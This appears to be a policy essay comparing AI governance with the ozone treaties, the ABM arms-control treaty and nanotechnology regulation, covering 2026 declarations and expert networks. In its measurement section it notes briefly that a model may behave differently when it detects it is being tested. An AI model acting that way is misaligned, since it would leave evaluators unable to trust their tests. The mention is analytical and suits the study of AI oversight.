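The most detailed international text of late 2026 is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Four non-profit organisations also signed, including LawZero, which Bengio is affiliated with, and SaferAI, whose staff include a chapter lead of the International AI Safety Report. Members of the expert community were thus parties to the declaration as well as advisers.

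The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits its signatories to a common framework, with shared technical standards, for testing advanced models and managing their risks. The signatories also say they need quick results on transparency, incident reporting and verification. These are familiar proposals from AI safety researchers, and the text cites the Seoul commitments of 2024 as a foundation. The companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). But signatories accept outside testing only "where appropriate", and they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. The Dutch government published it as a "diplomatic statement", which fairly describes its legal weight (*Paris Declaration on AI safety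 and security*, Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The Secretary-General has no power to impose such a framework.

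The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Poorer countries made a comparable demand over ozone, and the fund agreed in London met it. The AI demand is harder to meet because these countries want more access to the technology whose risks the framework is supposed to manage, whereas the ozone fund helped countries stop using a dangerous product.

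Britain has a third proposal. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that, after the Paris meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave its central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It refers to loss of control more directly than most official texts, but so far it is only a British negotiating aim.

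None of these texts legally obliges anyone to test, delay or withdraw a model. The Vienna Convention did not limit CFCs either, but the Montreal Protocol did so just two and a half years later, so a weak first agreement can lead to a strong one. However, the convention was a treaty with members and a procedure for adding binding protocols, and the declarations on AI have nothing comparable.

### Measurement, substitutes and producers

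Governments negotiating over CFCs could also count the tonnes that each country produced, and scientists could measure chlorine in the air. After 1987, scientists concluded that Antarctic ozone would recover only if chlorine fell from about three parts per billion to two. That figure gave negotiators a target from which they could calculate the necessary cuts.

AI has no equivalent measure. Regulators can count the computing operations used to train a model, but Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the risk more directly, but their results do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. Unlike a gas, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Until researchers have better tests, a treaty could require companies to follow certain procedures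 but could not easily set a limit on danger itself.

AI also lacks cheap substitutes. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, and the coolant was only a small part of its price, but nobody can yet offer an AI system that is equally capable and reliably safe. A company that delays its best model may lose customers to a rival, and a government that restrains its developers may fear losing a military or economic lead. CFCs were also a small part of the business of the companies that gave them up, bringing in about 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and 0.5% of Hoechst's. Advanced models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes their position closer to the strawberry growers' than to DuPont's.

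The small number of producers is the most favourable part of the comparison. Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an agreement among a few companies and governments could cover most leading models. But almost all CFC-producing countries joined the Montreal Protocol at the start, whereas an AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out most leading developers. The group of producers is also harder to keep small. The Singapore Consensus estimates that models whose weights anyone can download are only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and developers cannot recall them once they are public.

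The AI industry has begun to divide, as the chemical industry did in 1986. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September 2026, top executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. DuPont split from the rest of its industry when it expected to profit from selling a replacement for the product it was giving up. AI companies that favour a slowdown have no replacement to sell, but they could still benefit from rules that kept out new competitors.

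## Advisers in government and contacts across borders: nuclear arms control and AI

An effective agreement on AI would have to bind the United States and China, which are rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972, in which each promised to leave almost all of its territory undefended against nuclear missiles. The reasoning behind this strange promise came from American scientists and strategists, who took it into government as advisers and to Soviet scientists through unofficial meetings. AI safety researchers now use both routes. It is fairly easy to show that such experts reach officials, but much harder to show that they change officials' decisions, even for a treaty signed half a century ago.

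### Why a defence could make war likelier

In the 1950s, American nuclear strategists came to believe that peace depended on the ability to retaliate, because a government would not start a nuclear war if its victim could still destroy it afterwards. They therefore saw anything that weakened this ability as dangerous, including interceptors that shot down incoming missiles.

Suppose two hostile countries have 1,000 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's missiles. The victim could still fire the remaining 100 at the attacker's cities, so neither country has a reason to attack. Now suppose each country builds interceptors around its cities that can stop 100 warheads. If one country fired all 1,000 missiles at the other's cities, the interceptors would barely help, because 900 warheads would get through. But if a country first destroyed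 900 of its enemy's missiles, its interceptors could stop all 100 that remained. The defence would be useful mainly to whoever attacked first. In a crisis, each government would know that the other had worked this out too, and might attack because it feared being attacked.

The same defence would speed up the arms race. To get 100 warheads past the interceptors, a country would need to have 200 missiles left after a surprise attack. If it still expected to lose nine out of ten missiles in that attack, it would have to own 2,000 instead of 1,000, and its rival would want to respond to the increase.

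Many American officers found this reasoning odd. It seemed to follow, as the historian Marc Trachtenberg put it (quoted in Adler (1992), *The emergence of cooperation*), that the United States should perhaps neither aim at Soviet forces nor defend its own cities even if it could. Scholars still dispute the theory. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, reports that some doubt whether anyone can sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising kinds, while others think nuclear weapons prevent war whatever the exact balance.

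### From American advisers to Soviet scientists

Adler's study, published in the same journal issue as Haas's essay on epistemic communities, traces the idea from its inventors to the treaty. Many of the inventors were physicists who had worked in wartime weapons laboratories, or economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter studied how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were to surprise attack. The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to argue that enemies could both gain by limiting certain weapons. In autumn 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control, and an enlarged edition the following year sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies.

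These experts never formed a single school. Adler describes several factions that found common ground against their intellectual and political rivals, including strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), which draws lessons for AI policy from this case, says the opponents of missile defence had a high level of consensus on concrete policy goals. Both descriptions can be true if the factions disagreed about theory but agreed about what to do next. Cross may therefore overrate the importance of cohesion, since a divided community can still gain influence if it unites behind one measure.

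The experts entered government after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee. One member, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of an official study of nuclear defence, which convinced him that no defence could really protect Americans in a nuclear war. Under President Kennedy, Wiesner became the White House science adviser, Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and RAND analysts went to work for the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. By the mid-1960s McNamara wanted a treaty to limit missile defences.

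The argument reached Soviet scientists mainly through the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name. Before then, Soviet and American scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other. Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had called for an end to the arms race in 1955, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group, organised by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, met for ten years from 1965. Diplomats call such contacts "track two" diplomacy. Participants do not represent their governments, so they can explore positions that those governments have not adopted.

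According to Adler, the American government chose the strategists' ideas as the basis for its negotiations with Moscow, and the 1972 treaty embodied them. The treaty's text supports this. The two governments stated in its preamble that limits on missile defence would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war, so they identified the same problem as the strategists. They also came close to the strategists' remedy. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile base, and the governments cut this to one each in 1974.

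### What Soviet leaders heard

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista looked for evidence on the Soviet side. There is fairly good evidence that American scientists changed their Soviet colleagues' minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Two American scientists who met him before and after further informal talks that year found him more sympathetic afterwards. At the meetings, people the Soviet scientists had come to trust explained why limits would suit the Soviet Union too. The version of the argument they could have read in American journals concerned American interests.

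Some of these scientists also had personal or institutional connections to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to the prime minister and to members of the commission on arms control. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's group. But there is very little evidence that any scientist directly urged the leaders to accept limits. Soviet secrecy may explain why so little evidence survives, but we don't know what any missing records contained.

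The Soviet government eventually used the stability argument, both in public and in private messages to the Americans. It may have believed the argument, or found it the easiest way to signal that it was ready to bargain. It could also have learned the argument from American officials. Maurer notes that Moscow at first rejected President Johnson's proposal for talks, so the conversations of 1964 had not persuaded it to negotiate.

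Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Adler mentions that they feared falling behind American technology, wanted to make equality with the United States official, and hoped to save money for the civilian economy. They may also have concluded that missile defence did not work, in which case they gave up little by limiting it and did not need scientists to persuade them. If they still had hopes for the technology, the argument about stability best explains their decision. Historians lack the evidence to choose between these accounts, so Pugwash's influence on the treaty is plausible but unproven.

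### Cost, Vietnam and the search for advantage

The American records are much better, and they show that several people who shaped the treaty did not accept the strategists' theory. Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences while paying for the Vietnam War and a large programme of social reform. In Maurer's account, he also feared that conservatives would punish any president who limited American defences without a matching Soviet promise.

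His successor, Richard Nixon, wanted a missile defence. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics to produce a system that the Soviet Union could not match. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a defence with 12 major sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 on paying for its first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for all 12 sites. They began to support a strict treaty, because it would hold the Soviet Union to the level of defence that Congress would allow the United States.

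The State Department and the arms control agency wanted strict limits on missile defences because, like the strategists, they thought such defences were destabilising. The Defense Department supported the same proposal for a different purpose. That agreement ended when the Senate seemed ready to fund more sites and the Defense Department asked for four American sites to every Soviet one. Nixon eventually settled for equal numbers.

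Laird's camp also influenced the treaty, which allowed both countries to continue research and some testing, and allowed either to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Supporters of stability thought they had permanently limited a dangerous technology, but Laird and Packard saw the treaty as a pause in which the United States could improve its technology and wait for a more willing Congress.

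*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) gives more weight to Vietnam. The war had turned many Americans against military spending, and the missile defence was an early target. By late 1970 Nixon had made little progress towards ending the war or improving relations with China, and the White House hurried the arms talks because it needed a success. Nixon privately shared many of the critics' doubts about the resulting agreements but could get nothing better while Congress opposed new weapons. He nevertheless defended them in the strategists' language, telling Congress that they reduced "the causes of fear", a use of the strategists' ideas that Weiss would have called justification.

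These accounts weaken the case for the advisers' influence, but experts still played a part. The resistance in Congress, which both Maurer and Cameron treat as important, came partly from scientists. In 1969 many of them testified against missile defence, separating the technical questions from those that called for political judgement. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who usually spoke in public or advised the government part-time on defence were against it. The Senate vote was tied, so even a few changed votes would have mattered, but nobody can say how many the testimony changed, because senators also objected to the cost and doubted that the system would work.

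The United States would probably have built only a small missile defence even without the strategists. A treaty is harder to explain without them. They had made giving up a defence a respectable idea years before Laird found it useful, so even officials who rejected their theory could adopt their proposal.

### How long the agreements lasted

Governments accepted the strategists' conclusion about missile defenses but did not apply the principle behind it to other weapons. An agreement signed alongside the ABM Treaty froze the number of launchers for land-based missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, but it did not stop either country from putting several warheads on one missile. In 1985 Schelling complained that negotiators were arguing over numbers while ignoring changes in accuracy and speed that could make a surprise attack more tempting. Cameron points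 out that American leaders wanted to keep improving their weapons to reassure allies who depended on American protection. This helps explain why governments did not apply the principle more widely.

The treaty probably had little direct effect on the size of the arsenals. The Soviet stockpile kept growing after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full-scale attack. But the agreements were the first between the two powers to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, and they made later negotiations easier.

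The experts' access did not last either. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973. The ABM Treaty survived until 2002, when the United States withdrew under the clause that Laird's camp had insisted on. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Some older agreements continue, including the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but little remains of the part of arms control that the strategists did most to create.

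### How the AI safety community spreads its ideas

AI safety researchers had to build more of their own network than the nuclear strategists, who came out of wartime laboratories and military research institutes. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied how they built it. Their paper, cited earlier for the community's history, opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads a book on superintelligence, follows online forums and decides to work on the dangers of AI. After taking a job at a company that builds language models, the student keeps reading the safety papers that circulate on the forums. The community provides companionship, advice and reading at each step, and the student carries its ideas into the next workplace.

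Funding sped up this process. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which paid for organisations, research and media projects. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt that year, but the community kept growing. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the jobs its members now hold ensure that they will continue to have a say in debates about AI.

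Having a say in the debate is a form of access. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community itself, so their evidence shows how ideas and people spread but not what ministers or legislators did with them. Frazier's evidence has the same limit. He found concerns that began in the AI safety community among officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan. Frazier also noted that an open letter from industry leaders calling for a moratorium had done nothing to slow AI development.

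Members of a close network may also stop hearing objections. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws on the Ahmed study to warn about intellectual monoculture and a small group's outsized influence on policy. It proposes that researchers document their work so that outsiders can check it.

Others have worried that AI researchers are too divided. Belfield wrote in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that they already had access to top decision-makers in business and politics. But Belfield also reported doubts that those concerned with military AI were as united as the opponents of missile defence had been. If Adler is right about the factions of the 1960s, those opponents were less united than this comparison implies.

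### Paid fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Fellowships have been the most direct route into the US government. In an October investigation for Politico, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows were already involved in negotiations over AI rules. The foundation's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

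The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts. In November 2023, the Chronicle of Philanthropy described its purpose as helping policymakers who had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy and might struggle again with AI. Most fellows then had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

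Bordelon raised concerns that fellows might push distant catastrophes up the agenda at the expense of harms AI was already causing, and that they might help AI companies with ties to their funder, Open Philanthropy, which had been an early backer of OpenAI. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that a licensing system for advanced AI would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert.

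Open Philanthropy replied that it was separate from Horizon. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to the foundation when they began the fellowship, until they could set up their own organisation and pay the fellows directly. According to The New American, a conservative magazine that summarised the Politico report, Levine also dismissed concerns that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

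This answers the suggestion that Open Philanthropy picked the fellows, but not the broader complaint, because a funder can also influence policy by choosing which kinds of expertise to pay for. "Covert" now seems too strong, since Horizon publishes information about its past fellows and their placements. But a congressional office that takes a free AI specialist may still give less thought to subjects for which nobody offers a free specialist.

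The programme kept growing despite the criticism. Between 2022 and early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed more than 80 fellows, and it was then preparing 35 more, its largest group so far. Fellows had worked in the White House, the Commerce Department, the Department of War and Senate committees, on salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. In summer 2026 the institute was recruiting for 2027, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

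All of this is evidence of access, some of it at a high level, but there is little evidence that the access changed decisions. Export controls on advanced chips, for example, are weak evidence of influence. The Washington Examiner notes that effective altruists tend to support them as a way to limit China's military use of AI, but so do national security hawks, and the government might well have adopted them without the fellows. The licensing system that Raji feared did not become law in 2023 or 2024, which suggests that the fellows' influence had limits.

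Researchers could test the programme better by comparing offices that received a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but did not get one. They could then examine drafts of bills from before and after the fellow arrived. Crowley and colleagues did a cruder version of this when they counted bills containing research language. Nobody appears to have published the fuller comparison.

### The British and American institutes

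Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly called for a slower race towards very powerful AI. The American institute, part of a federal agency called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety in 2024. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluation group now called METR began. In Haas's terms, members of the community had moved into official posts.

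The institutes are better evidence of influence than the fellowships, because governments created them to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, as the researchers had asked. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, a report on a British workshop, suggests why officials agreed. The participants thought AI safety researchers had offered what governments like: numerical results, specific measures such as hiring experts to attack a model to find weaknesses, and additions to existing rules instead of sweeping new ones. They also thought public excitement about human extinction might have helped.

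That explanation is plausible but rests on the views of 13 people, four of whom worked for regulators. Most were interested in AI safety or critical theories of AI, and they did not examine how either government made its decision. ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas, so some official testing body might have appeared anyway. The community's influence is easier to see in what the institutes tested for and whom they hired. The institutes began with modest powers, since neither could stop a company from releasing a model.

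Both governments soon removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test models for risks to national security, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with excessive regulation. Testing therefore continued, but the governments presented it differently. Similarly, Laird could support the ABM Treaty because a limit on missile defences also served his own aims.

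### Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

AI researchers have also tried to copy Pugwash. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in England in October 2023. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In March 2024 the participants met in Beijing and proposed several red lines, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In their statement, they cited the cooperation between scientists and governments that had helped to prevent nuclear war. Further meetings followed in Venice and Shanghai.

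These meetings, like the Singapore Consensus, show that prominent scientists from both sides can agree on a text. Some Chinese participants advise their government, so the ideas can reach it. But there is no public evidence that the dialogues changed a decision in Beijing or Washington. The clearest official agreement came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese security experts had discussed AI and nuclear weapons in other unofficial talks beforehand. However, the United States had already adopted this policy for its own forces, so only China's agreement was new, and China's reasons for agreeing remain as hard to trace as Brezhnev's.

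Nuclear history suggests that such talks would need close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust to achieve more. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that compare nuclear technology with AI. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, examines American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex technologies required this cooperation and trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Companies and governments that wanted to share methods for controlling AI could face the same problem.

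In another work in the review, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each could destroy the other. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed one such idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The proposal borrows from nuclear deterrence, but a government can detect a missile launch more easily than it can judge how close a rival's laboratory is to a breakthrough.

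Verification is another difficulty. The Americans could watch for large radars and interceptor bases by satellite, so they did not have to rely on Soviet promises. For a later treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors have nothing comparable for AI. They suggest that it may be too early for arms control and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other about their military AI research. Verification methods may be a more useful subject for Chinese and Western scientists than another list of red lines, because a government that already wanted an agreement could use such methods whatever its reasons.

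## Losing the definition of a technology: nanotechnology

Nanotechnology had no agreed definition, unlike the interceptor in negotiations over missile defence. The definition that prevailed determined which dangers governments took seriously. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler made the word famous as a name for machines that would build things molecule by molecule, and warned that such machines could run out of control. By 2003 the US government was using the word mainly for research on very small structures and materials. Toxicologists who study fine particles then gave governments the account of the danger that was written into law.

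### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler argued in a 1981 paper that engineers who learned to design proteins could use them to make simple molecular machines, which could then make better ones. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described the eventual result as an assembler, a device that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that Drexler expected assemblers to build anything without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open the solar system to settlement.

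An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler, and after thirty doublings one machine would become about a billion. If such machines could run on natural materials outdoors, they might destroy whole ecosystems. This danger became known as the "grey goo" problem.

Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. Its guidelines, which Nanotechnology Now reproduces, would forbid artificial replicators that could copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment, and discourage designs that could evolve. Drexler argued that because the technology could be abused, the United States and its allies had to pursue the research vigorously.

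Drexler's circle had most of what Haas expects of an epistemic community, but little recognised expertise and few experiments. Its case rested mainly on calculations in Drexler's 1992 textbook. The circle did have access to politicians. Drexler testified in 1992 before a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore, who was enthusiastic. In April 2003 the House Science Committee heard testimony, published as *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), that the effects of nanotechnology might become the hardest issue facing policymakers in the coming decades.

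### A broader definition and a larger budget

In *Will Small be Beautiful*, the historian Patrick McCray (2005) traces how the government took up nanotechnology. In the mid-1990s Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, began planning a national research programme without the more extravagant claims. McCray explains that the official definition had three parts: research at lengths of 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), structures whose small size gives them new properties, and the ability to control matter on the atomic scale. Many chemists, physicists and materials scientists already worked at this scale, so the definition let them apply for the new money without working towards an assembler.

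Congress funded the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 with about $465 million, 72% more than the government had spent on such research the year before. Its supporters had borrowed freely from Drexler. Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee in 1998 about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. McCray describes Drexler and his allies as leading a movement that ended up bringing money to more conventional research. In *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, Keiper (2003) complained that scientists were using one name for two fields, one that might improve the world and another that might remake or destroy it.

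The supporters had good reason to keep Drexler's promises and drop the warnings. In April 2000, while they were seeking the money, the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* about self-replicating machines and called for a moratorium on research. McCray found no direct evidence that the essay affected the debate in Congress that summer. But a senator had just mentioned the "hysteria and fear" over genetically modified food, and it was easy to imagine a similar reaction to nanotechnology.

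### The study that Congress replaced

In May 2003 Drexler's supporters were close to getting an official review of "molecular manufacturing", the term Drexler now preferred for building with assemblers. A House bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, would have ordered a study to identify the main technical barriers and seek a consensus on whether the technology was feasible. If the reviewers decided it was, they would have estimated when it might arrive and recommended a research agenda.

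President Bush signed a different text on 3 December. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into larger structures without a machine to place them. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, objected that the study had lost its purpose because scientists had already achieved self-assembly. That slightly overstates the problem, since the study was meant to examine whether self-assembly could work for manufacturing. But it no longer had to address Drexler's proposal.

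In *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004), Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, told Semiconductor Digest that the Alliance's leaders had spoken to Senator John McCain's staff. They had said that the section was troublesome and that the government should concentrate on technologies with market potential in the next 15 years or so. Tinker doubted that a study, at a suggested price of $5 million, would produce more than a collection of Drexler's writings and conference papers.

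The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea that a cabal had removed the study. His explanation, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, was that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Tinker's account shows that the Alliance asked for the change, but it does not prove that McCain's staff agreed for commercial reasons, since prominent scientists also opposed Drexler.

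Drexler's concerns remained in the Act. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether the country needed standards for self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. It also told the programme to consider how nanotechnology might help to create artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. The Act's definition of nanotechnology has no size limits and is broad enough to cover assemblers. However, Congress removed the inquiry that might have established whether the dangers Drexler feared were possible.

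The Council's review, *A Matter of Size* (2006), briefly considered molecular manufacturing. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the reviewers wrote that the reliability of such systems was very difficult to predict and recommended experiments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the Act's specific spending authorisations for agencies ended with fiscal year 2008, but many of its other provisions have no end date. Congress has since changed the reviews from every three years to every four but kept the clause on self-assembly.

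### Drexler against Smalley

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley had urged Congress to fund the national programme, and credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the field. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. He said an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they moved would stick to them.

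In an open letter in 2003, Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers because they would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley then made a better objection. He argued that when a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they usually react in the wrong way. Enzymes avoid this by surrounding the molecules with a precise arrangement of other atoms, but they need water, and living things cannot make steel or silicon crystals. An assembler with enzyme-like tools could therefore build little beyond biological materials, while a dry one would need a chemistry that nobody knew.

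Drexler answered that a molecular factory would prevent most unwanted reactions by using conveyors and positioning devices to bring molecules together only where they were supposed to react. The 1992 textbook contained the supporting calculations. Smalley expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

Smalley did not show that assemblers were impossible. His original objection was to a design Drexler had not proposed, and chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work without much water. But Drexler could not point to a working device or a tested set of reactions. An exchange of letters could not settle the question, and Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. Congress passed the Act without one, eleven days before *Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange on 1 December.

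According to Baum, Smalley also worried that talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. In his last letter to Drexler, Smalley described essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. He wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children."

*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the exchange as part of a struggle over what nanotechnology meant, whose research counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it. Kaplan and Radin call this a highly political process that affects funding and legislation. McCray similarly describes scientists drawing a line between their own work and futuristic visions to protect their standing and funding. These motives help to explain why Smalley cared so much about a machine he thought nobody could build, though they do not make his chemistry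 wrong. In October 2004, *The incredible shrinking man* (Regis, 2004) described Drexler as an industry outcast.

### The toxicologists' warning

Toxicologists had a more familiar concern, that inhaled particles can damage the lungs. They knew from asbestos and air pollution that the harm depends on a particle's size and shape as well as its chemical composition. A gram of very small particles has far more surface than a gram of large ones, so it may react more with living tissue. Carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin, reminded some researchers of asbestos fibres. McCray and Eardley-Pryor note in *Take a Little Risk* that supporters and opponents of nanotechnology both used earlier controversies, including asbestos and recombinant DNA, to shape policy.

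In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. In April 2003 Vicki Colvin, who directed a Rice University research centre on the environmental effects of nanotechnology, warned Congress that public opinion of the technology could go from "wow" to "yuck", as it had with genetically modified organisms.

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their July 2004 report rejected a moratorium and found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. But it recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, that independent scientists assess their safety before companies put them in consumer products, and that labels list them. In 2006 Andrew Maynard and 13 colleagues, including Colvin,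 published a research agenda in *Nature*. They wanted instruments to measure nanoparticles in air and water, tests of toxicity, models to predict harm, methods for assessing products from manufacture to disposal, and research programmes to organise the work. They expected parts of the agenda to take up to 15 years.

These researchers came closer to Haas's definition than Drexler's circle did, because they had established expertise and shared methods for testing their claims. They were less successful at getting funding. The 2003 Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, of which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would get about $25 million, or 0.7%.

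### From voluntary reports to binding rules

The main American law on chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act, was poorly suited to the toxicologists' concern. Companies must notify the EPA before they make a new chemical, but the agency defines a chemical by its molecular identity, regardless of particle size. A nanoscale version of a substance already on the EPA's list therefore did not count as new. The EPA did treat carbon nanotubes as new, because it considers them distinct from graphite and other forms of carbon. By the end of 2008 the agency had reviewed more than fifty notices for new nanomaterials and in some cases had required gloves, respirators or limits on releases.

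The EPA first tried a voluntary programme for nanomaterials already on sale, inviting companies in January 2008 to send in what they knew about their products. It approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) records that 29 companies or associations had provided information on 123 materials by that December. Only four companies had agreed to take part in the testing programme. Britain's voluntary scheme, which began in 2006, had received 11 submissions.

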